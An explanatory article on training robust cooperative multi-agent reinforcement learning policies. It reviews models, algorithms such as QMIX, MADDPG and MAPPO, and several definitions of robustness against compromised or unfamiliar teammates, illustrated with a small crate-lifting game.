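# Training Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies Without Adversarial Perturbations

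## Cooperative multi-agent learning and the problem of unreliable teammates

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In the cooperative case, they all receive the same reward. Much of the research uses the combat game StarCraft II, with each agent controlling one unit. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) names robot swarms and autonomous cars as practical uses. The agents usually learn together in simulation, where every teammate works as intended. In deployment, a hardware or software fault can make a robot lose control, or an intruder can take it over. Robustness is, loosely, the team's ability to keep earning reward when that happens.

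### The standard model of a team

Researchers usually model such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Amato (2024) defines in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. At each step the environment is in a state s, which includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the position of every robot. The agents do not see the state. Agent i receives a partial observation o_i and keeps a history h_i of its past observations and actions. Its policy π_i(a_i | h_i) gives the probability of each action a_i given that history.

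All agents act at the same moment. The transition function T(s, **a**, s′) gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agents take joint action **a**, and the reward function R(s, **a**) gives a single reward for the whole team. An observation function then governs what each agent sees next. The model also includes the set of agents, a distribution over starting states, and either a fixed number of steps (the horizon) or a discount factor γ.

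The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The team's discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value of a joint policy is its average discounted return. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The joint policy is the product of the individual policies: π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × π_n(a_n | h_n). Given their histories, the agents therefore choose their actions independently. They can coordinate only through what each has observed and what training has built into its policy about the others.

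Finding the best joint policy is very hard. Amato estimates that an agent with |A| actions, |O| possible observations and a horizon H has roughly |A|^(|O|^H) deterministic policies. With two actions, two observations and five steps, one agent has about 4.3 billion policies, and a team of two has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of policies. In practice, researchers train neural networks to find a good policy rather than the best one.

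### Centralised training and three common algorithms

Most of this training happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use information that the agents will lack later, such as the full state, every agent's actions and even the agents' policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Researchers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach to cooperative problems. Amato knows of no formal definition of the term and applies it to any method that learns using something unavailable during execution.

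Researchers working on robustness often add a defence to one of three algorithms of this kind. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced one of them, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. Each agent has an actor, a network that turns the agent's own observation into one definite action, and a critic, a network that estimates the return from the observations and actions of all agents. While the other agents are still learning, the environment seems to any one agent to keep changing. Giving the critic everyone's actions addresses this problem because, once those actions are known, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on which policies produced them. Amato notes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, though centralised critics still are.

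QMIX learns a value Q_i(h_i, a_i) for each agent and a mixing network that combines these into a team value, Q_tot. The weights of the mixing network cannot be negative, so a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's (∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0). Each agent can therefore pick the action with its own highest value, and the resulting joint action also has the highest Q_tot. Because of this constraint, QMIX cannot exactly represent tasks in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same step. Rashid and colleagues also assume that every agent always contributes to the global reward, which is no longer true once a teammate works against the team.

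MAPPO adapts proximal policy optimization, a single-agent method that clips each update to limit how far the policy can move at once. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) gave MAPPO a value function that uses global information during training and is discarded afterwards. MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX on most StarCraft maps, and on one hard map its median win rate was 88%, compared with 9% for QMIX. Yu and colleagues had agents of the same kind share one network.

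### Measuring how much an agent's actions depend on what it has seen

An agent reacts to its teammates through its history, so how much its actions depend on that history limits how much it can react to them. Information theory provides a way to measure this dependence.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is and is defined in bits as H(a) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂[p(a)/q(a)], measures how much a probability distribution p differs from another distribution q. It is zero when the two are identical.

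The mutual information between history and action, I(h;a) = H(a) − H(a|h), is how much knowing the history reduces the entropy of the action, where H(a|h) is the average entropy of the action once the history is known. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also expresses mutual information as the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities in each history and the overall action frequencies, averaged over histories.

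For example, a robot might see its teammate half the time. It either advances or waits, advancing with probability 0.9 when it sees the teammate and 0.1 when it doesn't. Overall it advances half the time, so H(a) = 1 bit. Given the history, the action's entropy is only 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The average KL divergence between the action distribution given the history and the overall action distribution is the same: 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the mutual information would fall to 0.029 bits.

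Low mutual information does not mean random behaviour. A robot that always advances has zero entropy and zero mutual information, while one that tosses a fair coin at every step has the highest possible entropy and, again, zero mutual information. (Readers who go to the 2023 preprint of the work by Li and colleagues, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), will find the joint entropy H(h,a) printed where H(a|h) belongs. With the numbers above, that formula would give −0.469 bits, and mutual information is never negative.)

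### How teams come to depend on their members

Cooperative tasks require some dependence on teammates. For example, StarCraft units must take account of each other to concentrate their fire on one enemy. But in nominal training, where every agent follows its own policy without interference, the reward does not distinguish this useful dependence from habits that work only because teammates never fail. Such training rarely includes histories in which a teammate has gone badly wrong, so it does little to correct how the policy would act in them. Sharing one network narrows the experience further, since each agent then trains only with copies of itself.

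An appendix to the preprint that proposes MIR3, a penalty on mutual information, describes ten simulated robots that start at random places in an arena and learn, with MADDPG, to gather at one spot, a task called rendezvous. During training the robots stay put once they have gathered. According to the preprint, they learned from this to pack tightly together first and then wait for the rest to join. The researchers then froze the policies and trained an attacker to control one member of the team. The attacker first slowed the gathering by drawing most of the group away from the robots that had yet to join. It then kept its distance while the others kept waiting for it.

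Robots trained with MIR3, which had not met an attacker in training either, chased the fleeing attacker in the same simulation instead of waiting. Training against simulated adversaries did not cure the waiting habit, as teams trained with three such methods moved slowly towards the attacker and stopped far from it. However, the evidence consists of plotted trajectories and the researchers' interpretation of them, and no experiment in the preprint isolates the waiting rule as the cause. The MADDPG team failed to gather in a trial with ten real robots in a two-metre arena, but this does not settle the matter because friction, inaccurate sensing and imprecise motors also disturbed the team.

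Li and colleagues describe a related failure in StarCraft. When one of four units was compromised, the other MADDPG units walked forward without attacking, and the enemy killed them. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the agents had adapted too closely to the teammates they trained with.

### What "without adversarial perturbations" means

The usual remedy is to simulate failures during training, by letting an attacker control some of the agents or by corrupting their observations and actions. This takes much more computation as teams grow. Each agent may be sound or compromised, so a team of ten has 1,023 threat scenarios with at least one compromised member.

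In training without adversarial perturbations, no attacker controls a team member, and no one deliberately corrupts the observations, actions, messages, rewards or environment from which the agents learn. This restriction applies only to training, so researchers can still test the policies under any attack. Li and colleagues, for example, train MIR3 with no adversary present, then freeze the policies and train a worst-case attacker against them.

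A few training practices come close to adversarial perturbation. The most common is exploration noise, which ordinary algorithms depend on because an agent that never tries an unusual action cannot find out whether it is better. In the StarCraft experiments of the MIR3 preprint, QMIX agents began by choosing every action at random and reduced the random share to 5% over 100,000 steps. Even at that final rate, at least one agent in a team of four chooses at random in about 19% of steps. MADDPG agents also acted with a noise setting of 0.1. Teams trained without attacks therefore have some experience of erratic teammates, so they are not a disturbance-free baseline for comparison with adversarial training. Exploration noise still counts as non-adversarial, since nobody selects it to hurt the team. It probably also prepares a team poorly for a lasting failure, such as a broken robot, because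 a teammate that makes one random move usually returns to its policy at the next step.

Other methods are harder to classify because they compute a harmful perturbation but use it only in the learning update, so the agents never carry out perturbed actions in the environment. ERNIE, by Alexander Bukharin and colleagues, adds a penalty on how steeply the value function changes under the worst small perturbation. M3DDPG, an extension of MADDPG, shifts the other agents' actions in a harmful direction before the critic evaluates them. Li and colleagues group both with methods that treat all other agents as adversaries, which is correct on a strict reading because both search for a worst case during training. M3DDPG belongs with adversarial training because its critic learns from perturbed actions. ERNIE is a hybrid that uses a small attack to compute its penalty, so its results are weak evidence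 that a team can do without attacks altogether.

Training doesn't need to search for the worst case when a formula gives it. Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor derived penalties that protect a single agent against a set of possible rewards and transition probabilities. The derivation uses the worst member of the set, but the agent never encounters it and no attacker has to find it, so such methods count as training without perturbations.

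Training with partners that vary but do not attack is also non-adversarial. Lowe and colleagues observed that agents in competitive games can overfit to their competitors and fail when those competitors change strategy. They therefore trained K sub-policies for each agent and drew one at random for every agent at the start of each episode, so that each sub-policy had to do well, on average, with and against many others. This variety can make a partner hard to work with, but in a cooperative task every sub-policy is still trained to raise the team's return. Seeking out the partners with whom the team scores worst would be max-min optimization over partners, and therefore adversarial.

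## What counts as robustness to other agents' behaviour

Training without attackers leaves open what the team should withstand. Researchers define robustness in several ways, which differ in what behaviour they allow from other agents and in how they combine the results. Even in a very small game, different definitions can favour opposite policies.

Suppose two robots can lift a heavy crate together, or either can fetch a light one alone. Each robot simultaneously chooses Cooperate, Solo or Idle. The team earns 10 if both choose Cooperate, 6 if at least one chooses Solo, and 0 otherwise.

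| Agent's choice | Teammate cooperates | Teammate plays Solo | Teammate idles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Solo | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Idle | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Idle never earns more than Solo, so the real choice is between Cooperate and Solo. Nominal training selects Cooperate and earns 10.

### The worst case over compromised teammates

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, the work that proposes MIR3, describes unreliable teammates with an action-adversarial Dec-POMDP. This is the standard team model with one addition, a set of partitions Φ = {0,1}^N for a team of N agents. A partition φ is a list of N zeros and ones. If φ_i = 1, an attacker's policy π_α,i replaces the policy of agent i, and if φ_i = 0, agent i follows its own policy. The joint policy becomes

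π̂(**a** | **h**, φ) = ∏_i [φ_i π_α,i(a_i | h_i, φ) + (1 − φ_i) π_i(a_i | h_i)].

The next state and the reward then depend on the actions that the agents actually take. If φ contains only zeros, the model is an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Every other partition is a threat scenario. With ten agents, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 threat scenarios, and each additional agent roughly doubles the number.

For a given threat scenario and a fixed team policy π, the attacker looks for

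π_α* ∈ argmin over π_α of V_{π,π_α}(s, φ),

where V is the team's value. The attacker has the same observations and actions as the agents it replaces, but its policy may depend on φ. It therefore knows which agents are compromised, while the sound agents do not. A worst-case attacker always exists. Because the sound agents' policies no longer change, they behave like part of the environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward reversed.

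The defenders' objective adds the value under attack to the nominal value:

π* ∈ argmax over π of { V_π(s) + E_{φ∼p(Φ^α)} [ min over π_α of V_{π,π_α}(s, φ) ] }.

Here Φ^α is the set of threat scenarios and p gives the probability of each. The minimum is over the attackers' actions only, and the objective averages over which agents are compromised. Taking the minimum over threat scenarios as well would make the attacked term useless, because Φ^α includes the scenario in which every agent is compromised and the team's policy has no effect.

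In the crate example, suppose one agent is compromised and the sound agent cooperates with probability x and otherwise plays Solo. The team earns 6 + 4x on average if the compromised agent cooperates, 6 if it plays Solo, and 6(1 − x) if it idles. A worst-case attacker therefore idles, so the sound agent does best by always playing Solo (x = 0), which guarantees the team 6. If the sound agent always cooperated, the team could earn 0.

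An agent that can watch its teammates for many steps can change how it weighs threat scenarios during an episode. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) give each agent a hidden type θ, either cooperative or adversarial, that is fixed for the episode. (In distributed computing, a Byzantine failure is one in which a component may do anything.) They assume that at most one agent is under attack at a time and distinguish two kinds of robust policy. An ex ante robust policy maximises the expected worst-case value under the prior p(θ), whatever the agent has seen. An ex interim robust policy instead uses the posterior p(θ | H), which the agent updates from its history H by Bayes' rule.

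Suppose the two robots play the crate game many times, and the teammate either always cooperates or always idles, with equal probability. Cooperate earns 5 in expectation and Solo earns 6, so the ex ante agent plays Solo in every round. The ex interim agent also begins with Solo, but it learns the teammate's type in the first round. If the teammate is cooperative, the agent cooperates from the second round on, and its reward rises from 6 to 10.

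Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst-case attacker, provided the prior gives every type nonzero probability. The proof relies on the agent's beliefs converging to the true type. This may take too long in practice, since an attacker that imitates a normal teammate until a decisive moment gives the agent no evidence of its type beforehand. Ex ante and ex interim equilibria both exist in finite problems if policies can be stochastic, but there may be no equilibrium in deterministic policies, whereas an ordinary Dec-POMDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

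### Bayesian regret and the severity of an attack

Many faults do less harm than a worst-case attacker would. For example, a faulty robot might idle a quarter of the time and cooperate otherwise. Cooperating with it earns 7.5 on average, so an agent that plays Solo to be safe earns 1.5 less.

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, allow for such cases with a continuum of attacker types. Type 0 maximises the team's reward, type 1 minimises it, and the types between them pursue other objectives. If v is the compromised agent, θ its type, ρ its policy and b₀ the prior over v and θ, the Bayesian regret of a team policy π is

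R(π) = E_{(v,θ)∼b₀} [ max over π′ of V^{π′,ρ} − V^{π,ρ} ].

The first term is the most the sound agents could earn if they knew which agent was compromised and how it behaved. Regret therefore measures only avoidable losses. If the teammate always plays Solo, the team earns 6 instead of the nominal 10, but Cooperate and Solo both have zero regret because 6 is the most the team could earn with that teammate.

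Suppose the teammate idles with probability q and cooperates otherwise. Cooperate then has a Bayesian regret of 6q and Solo has 4(1 − q), so Cooperate is better if q is below 0.4. Comparing average rewards, 10(1 − q) against 6, gives the same threshold. The thresholds match because the first term in the formula does not depend on the policy being evaluated. For a fixed prior and fixed attackers, minimising Bayesian regret therefore selects the same policy as maximising average value.

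Kazari and Dán also define the severity of an attack, using a reference policy π₀ that is optimal when nobody is compromised:

η_ρ = (V_max − V^{π₀,ρ}) / (V_max − V_min).

V_max is the team's value without an attack, and V_min is the lowest value that the compromised agent can impose on teammates who follow π₀. In the example, π₀ is Cooperate, V_max is 10 and V_min is 0. A teammate that always idles has a severity of 1, one that always plays Solo has 0.4, and one that idles a quarter of the time has 0.25. Severity measures the harm to the reference team, so a severe attack may not harm a team with another policy. For example, the idling teammate does not harm an agent that plays Solo.

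Preparing only for the worst case can lose reward when attacks are mild. Kazari and Dán divide attacks into K equal ranges of severity and consider the max-min policy for each range, which does best against the most harmful attack in that range. If the agents can observe the full state, the regret of the policy for range k is at most k(V_max − V_min)/K against any attack in that range. In the example, a single range gives a bound of 10, and the max-min policy is Solo. With four ranges, the bound for the mildest attacks is 2.5, and the max-min policy for that range is Cooperate, whose actual regret there is zero.

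In a large game, nobody can compute the first term of the regret exactly. Kazari and Dán estimate it by training a defender that knows the attacker's type. In a StarCraft task with five units, this informed defender won 94% of games against an attack from the second-mildest of four severity ranges, while BATPAL, their method of training against several attackers, won 55%. Against the most severe range, the figures were 73% and 70%. BATPAL thus won more often against the harsher attack and came much closer to the estimated best result. However, the informed defender provides only a rough upper limit. In a navigation task under the mildest attack, its normalised reward was 0.84, lower than BATPAL's 0.87.

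### Uncertain rewards, transitions and observations

Another line of work treats the environment itself as uncertain. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020), use a robust Markov game, in which agents observe the state and each agent i may have its own reward function R_i. In place of a single reward function and a single transition function, each state has a set of possible ones. An imaginary player called nature picks the member of the set that is worst for the agent. The robust value of a state s for agent i satisfies

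V̄_i(s) = max over π_i of min over R_i, P of E_{**a**∼π} [ R_i(s, **a**) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, **a**) V̄_i(s′) ].

The minimum is taken over the uncertainty sets for state s, so nature can choose separately in each state. *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) calls this condition s-rectangularity. A joint policy is a robust Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own worst-case value by changing only its own policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the uncertainty sets are compact (closed and bounded, in this setting).

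Suppose the reward for joint cooperation in the crate game could range from 7 to 10. Joint cooperation is still a robust equilibrium, since an agent that switches to Solo would get 6 instead of at least 7. If the reward could be as low as 5, switching would raise the worst-case value by 1, so joint cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. *Roping in Uncertainty* calls this possible gain the robust suboptimality gap. Joint Solo is an equilibrium in both cases, because a single agent cannot change the reward of 6 by switching.

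This kind of robustness does not protect against a faulty teammate, because the definition assumes that the other agents keep to their equilibrium policies. Joint cooperation is a robust equilibrium when it is worth at least 7, but the team still earns nothing if one member idles. Zhang and colleagues note this limitation and distinguish their model from work on opponents whose policies change between training and testing.

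Researchers can widen the uncertainty set to include such changes. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces "fictitious" uncertainty sets, which cover the environment and the other agents' behaviour together. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) adopts these sets, so each agent prepares for the combined uncertainty that the others create. The goal is a robust Nash equilibrium or a robust coarse correlated equilibrium. In the latter, the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, and no agent can improve its worst case by deciding in advance to ignore the signal.

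It is harder to guarantee that a solution exists when the agents' observations are uncertain. In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022), Han, Su and colleagues give each agent an adversary that knows the true state and can show the agent another state from a permitted set. The environment still transitions from the true state. Every fixed team policy has a worst-case adversary, but there may be no team policy with the highest worst-case value in every state.

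An extension of the crate game shows the conflict. Suppose the game also has a faulty state, in which the crate is stuck and joint cooperation earns 0, and the adversaries can make either state look like the other. Always cooperating guarantees 10 in the normal state but 0 in the faulty one, while always playing Solo guarantees 6 in both. Cooperating only when the state looks normal still guarantees only 0 in the faulty state, because the adversaries can make it look normal to both agents. No policy guarantees both 10 in the normal state and 6 in the faulty one.

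Joint Solo is still an equilibrium in this small game, but Han and colleagues construct another game in which no set of policies is a robust equilibrium in all states at once. The agents and adversaries have an equilibrium in each state taken separately, but the equilibria for different states can require different responses to the same observation.

Han and colleagues therefore propose a weaker goal, the robust agent policy, which maximises the worst-case value averaged over the distribution of starting states. Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions, because the starting probabilities determine how to weigh one state's value against another's. In the extended crate game, it selects Cooperate if the probability of starting in the normal state is above 0.6 and Solo if it is lower.

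### Exploitability in competitive games

An agent in a competitive game trains against opponents that try to beat it, but it may learn to beat only those opponents. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty et al., 2023) reports that earlier researchers defeated strong agents trained by self-play, or against copies of themselves, using attackers trained for less than 3% as many steps.

Exploitability measures this weakness. In a two-player zero-sum game, it usually means how much a player loses, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent that does best against it. Liu and colleagues use a one-sided version that also covers partial control of another agent. The other agent follows its usual policy π̂_α with probability 1 − ε at each step and the attacker's policy π_α with probability ε. The exploitability of the victim's policy π_ν is then

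Expl(π_ν) = − min over π_α of V(π_ν, (1 − ε)π̂_α + επ_α).

A lower number means a more robust policy. The formula leaves out the value of the game, which would add the same constant for every victim policy without changing their order. The measure is one-sided because only the victim has to be hard to exploit. An equilibrium between victim and attacker would provide such a policy, but it would also require the attacker to be unexploitable.

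The same formula applies if the two agents normally cooperate. In the crate game, Cooperate then has an exploitability of −10(1 − ε), since the worst the attacker can do is idle whenever it has control. Solo has an exploitability of −6, so Cooperate is more robust if the attacker has control less than 40% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also prove that partial control can reduce the victim's value by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² when each reward lies between 0 and 1. This guarantee is weak for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, the total return cannot exceed 100 and the bound is 20,000ε, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.005. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose, especially when γ is close to 1.

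### Performance with unseen cooperative partners

A partner can also cause trouble without any fault or hostility, because it learned to cooperate in a different way. Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of working with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on a strategy beforehand. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) describes each team composition as a scenario σ, made up of copies of the policy under test and background players. The background players have at least partly the same goals as the agent, which rules out deliberate sabotage, but they may differ in how much they value the others' rewards or how strongly they avoid losses.

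The utility U(π, σ) is the average return of the agents that follow the tested policy π. If U*(σ) is the highest utility that any policy could achieve in the scenario, the regret is R(π, σ) = U*(σ) − U(π, σ). Over a set of scenarios Σ, Villin and colleagues consider the average utility and two worst-case measures:

U_min(π, Σ) = min over σ of U(π, σ), and R_max(π, Σ) = max over σ of R(π, σ).

They recommend maximising U_min when performance must not fall below some threshold, as in surgery, where a bad enough outcome is unacceptable even if no policy could have done much better. Minimising R_max avoids decisions that turn out much worse than the best available one.

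Suppose the unfamiliar partner in the crate game will either cooperate or idle. Maximising U_min selects Solo, but minimising the worst-case regret selects a mixture. The best possible result is 10 with the cooperating partner and 6 with the idling one, so an agent that cooperates with probability x and otherwise plays Solo has a regret of 4(1 − x) with the first and 6x with the second. The larger of the two is smallest at x = 0.4, where both are 2.4. The worst-case regret is 6 for always cooperating and 4 for always playing Solo.

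The result changes if a copy of the same policy replaces the cooperating partner. The copy cooperates with probability x, so the regret with it is 4(1 − x²). Setting this equal to 6x gives x = 0.5 and a regret of 3. The agent cooperates more often than before because raising x also makes its partner cooperate more.

### Robustness and resilience

All of these definitions concern reward while other agents misbehave or the environment is uncertain. A disturbance may also end, and then it matters whether the team recovers. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier work often uses the two words interchangeably, and they define them separately. If u is a disturbance from a set 𝒰 and ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states,

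J_robust(π) = E_{u∼𝒰} E_{s₀∼ρ₀} E_{π,u} [ Σ γ^t r_t ].

The disturbance continues while the team earns this return. For resilience, the episode begins in a state s_u that the disturbance has produced, and nothing disturbs the team afterwards:

J_resilience(π) = E_{u∼𝒰} E_{s_u∼ρ_u} E_π [ Σ γ^t r_t ].

In a power grid, for example, robustness is how much of the supply continues during an earthquake, and resilience is how well the grid recovers afterwards. This measure of robustness averages over disturbances, so a policy can score well and still fail badly under one of them.

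A team can have either property without the other. Suppose a teammate in the repeated crate game idles for three rounds and then cooperates again. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 during the fault and 10 per round afterwards, so it is resilient but not robust. Another agent might cooperate until it sees its teammate idle, then play Solo from then on. It earns 0, 6 and 6 during the fault, an average of 4, but only 6 per round afterwards, so it is robust but not resilient. An agent that also switches to Solo, but returns to Cooperate once it sees its teammate cooperate, earns the same during the fault and 10 per round from the second round after it.

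### How the set of behaviours and their weights decide the result

After researchers agree on a formula, they must still decide how much the attacked value should count. Let w be its weight in the defenders' objective from the MIR3 work, which used w = 1. In the one-step crate game with exactly one agent compromised, joint cooperation scores 10 + 0w and joint Solo scores 6 + 6w. The pair should cooperate if w is below 2/3 and play Solo if it is higher. Randomising, or giving the two agents different roles, never scores higher than the better of these two policies.

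The comparison also depends on the set of threat scenarios. Both the 2023 preprint on MIR3 and the journal version include the scenario in which both agents are compromised. If all three threat scenarios are equally likely, the average attacked value of joint Solo falls from 6 to 4 and the threshold for w rises from 2/3 to 1, so joint cooperation and joint Solo tie at 10 with the published weight. The added scenario changes the comparison, even though the team's policy makes no difference in it, because it reduces the probability of the scenarios where the policy matters.

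The effect can be much larger in bigger teams. Of the 1,023 threat scenarios for ten agents, only 55 have one or two compromised members. Equal weights would therefore put about 95% of the attacked term's weight on scenarios with at least three compromised agents. That weighting would poorly suit the operator of a robot swarm who expects an occasional breakdown.

Researchers also cannot assume that robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over to another. Li, Mao and colleagues found in their experiments that policies able to withstand noise in all agents' actions could fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. Calling a team robust is therefore vague unless one specifies which behaviours of the other agents it should withstand and how much weight each behaviour carries.

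## How training with attackers and noise works

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) trained single simulated robots against an adversary that pushed them with destabilising forces. Both learned at the same time, the robot to raise its reward and the adversary to lower it.

Multi-agent methods follow a similar loop. The algorithm chooses which agents to perturb and whether to change their observations or their actions. It finds a perturbation, usually by searching for one that lowers the team's reward, and then updates the team's policies to increase the reward under that perturbation. It then continues the search against the updated policies.

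To train with random noise, the algorithm adds random numbers to the observations or replaces some actions with random ones. This requires no search, and the team otherwise learns as usual. However, random actions rarely form a sustained attack. An agent choosing at random among five actions has about a one in ten million chance of carrying out a particular ten-step sequence, whereas a learned attacker can find such a sequence and repeat it.

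### Treating every teammate as an adversary

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, built M3DDPG on MADDPG. It trains agent i as though all the other agents were trying to lower the return that the agent's centralised critic estimates. If o stands for all agents' observations, μ_i for the policy of agent i and a_−i for the actions of the others, the objective is

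max over μ_i of min over a_−i ∈ B_−i of Q_i(o, μ_i(o_i), a_−i),

where B_−i is the limited set of actions that the others may take.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical when Q_i is a neural network and the actions are continuous. M3DDPG instead takes one gradient step from the others' current actions:

a*_−i = a_−i − α ∇Q_i(o, a_i, a_−i).

The gradient is with respect to a_−i, and the step size α sets the perturbation's strength. A separate attacker network is unnecessary because the critic already shows which changes would do harm.

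The algorithm applies the perturbation only when it learns from stored experience. The critic's target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next step, with the others' next actions shifted in the harmful direction. To update an actor, the algorithm shifts the others' current actions, keeps the action that the agent's own policy chooses, and adjusts that policy to raise the resulting value. *SAJA* (2025) describes a variant in which all agents share one critic. This variant perturbs the whole joint target action at once, with a scale of 0.001.

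Suppose a teammate's action is a single number a and the critic's estimate is 10 − 4(a − 0.5)². If the teammate currently chooses 0.25, the estimate is 9.75 and its gradient is 2. With α = 0.1, M3DDPG trains the agent as though the teammate had chosen 0.25 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.05, which lowers the estimate by 0.56 to 9.19. But if the teammate could move by up to 0.5, its worst action would be −0.25, which lowers the estimate by 2 to 7.75.

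The step does nothing if the teammate already chooses 0.5, because the gradient is zero at the best action. Ordinary training moves every agent in a cooperative team towards actions where the gradient of the shared value is zero. In practice the gradient rarely reaches exactly zero, because each agent acts on its own observation while the critic uses everyone's, but the attack probably still weakens as the team learns to coordinate.

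Sun, Kim and How (2021), in *ROMAX*, replace the gradient step with a lower bound on the critic's estimate over the whole set B_−i. The critic consists of units that output their input z if it is positive and zero otherwise. If z must lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, ROMAX allows the unit to output any x that satisfies

x ≥ 0, x ≥ z and x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 3, for example, an input of 1 may produce any output from 1 to 1.5 instead of exactly 1. These constraints are linear, so a computer can minimise the relaxed critic efficiently. The true output is always among the permitted ones, so the relaxed minimum is never higher than the true minimum. In the earlier example, ROMAX would therefore return 7.75 or less, whereas M3DDPG returns 9.19, an unsafe overestimate of the minimum.

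The actor then maximises (1 − κ)Q_i + κQ̄_i, where Q̄_i is the lower bound and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. The critic's target uses the same mixture. Sun and colleagues keep part of the original estimate because the bound can be very loose early in training, and using it alone would make learning unstable.

The guarantee they describe as certified robustness covers only the critic's output, so if the critic's value estimate for an action is wrong, the bound applies to that wrong estimate. Their experiments also limited the perturbation to a radius of at most 0.1 around the other agents' current actions, which may not cover a teammate that does something entirely different. Both of their test games had opposing sides, so the results are weak evidence about purely cooperative teams.

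### Inferring who is compromised

Other methods assume that only some agents are compromised and that the team does not know which. Eleni Nisioti, Daan Bloembergen and Michael Kaisers proposed one such method, ROM-Q, in 2021. Li, Guo and colleagues describe it as treating each agent as potentially adversarial, and they note that several agents may be under attack at once. They classify ROM-Q as an ex ante method because it does not identify the current threat scenario.

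In EIR-MAPPO, each uncompromised agent forms a belief about which agent, if any, an attacker controls, and its policy takes that belief as an extra input. The attacker controls at most one agent in each training episode.

Bayes' rule shows how such a belief should change. Suppose a teammate either advances or waits, and that a sound teammate advances with probability 0.9 and a compromised one with probability 0.2. The agent initially puts the probability of compromise at 0.2. If the teammate waits, the probability rises to 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67. If it waits again, the probability rises to 0.94. An agent cannot do this calculation after deployment, because it doesn't know the action probabilities of its teammates or of the attacker. EIR-MAPPO therefore trains a neural network to estimate the belief from the history, using the simulator's record of which agents were compromised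 as the training target.

The team and the attacker learn from the same episodes with opposite goals. If agent 3 is compromised, the episode updates the attacker's policy for agent 3 and the cooperative policies of the other agents, but not agent 3's own cooperative policy. The attacker also learns faster than the team, so it has time to approach its most harmful response while the team barely changes. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that this arrangement converges with probability 1 to an ex interim equilibrium under certain assumptions. Guaranteeing convergence to the best solution from a limited number of samples, without restrictive assumptions, remains an open problem.

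They also trained a version without beliefs and examined how it behaved in StarCraft games where four units, one of them compromised, fought three enemies. The units sometimes stepped out of the enemies' range to draw them forward, but they split their fire between two targets. In one game, the compromised unit advanced and two units at half health retreated, apparently expecting it to cover them, which left a weaker ally exposed. With beliefs, the weak units retreated while a healthy one shielded them, and the team concentrated its fire. These are the researchers' interpretations of selected games, so they illustrate what beliefs may contribute but don't measure it.

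### Populations of attackers and attacks on coordination

A single attacker may find only one weakness. RAP, originally a single-agent method, trains a population of attackers, but Kazari and Dán point out that they all minimise the same reward and nothing makes them behave differently from one another. ROMANCE, introduced by Lei Yuan and colleagues in 2023, evolves a population of attackers that can each attack any agent, but only a limited number of times. According to Lee, Kang and colleagues in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ROMANCE gets varied attacks by using several random seeds to learn at which steps an attack matters most.

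The Wolfpack attack, which appeared at ICML in 2025, coordinates its strikes, targeting agents one after another to amplify the disruption. The WALL framework uses this attack to train teams. ROMANCE and Wolfpack both make the agents they target take actions with low estimated value. In QMIX, for instance, an attacker can pick the action that minimises an agent's own value Q_i, which cannot raise the team value Q_tot.

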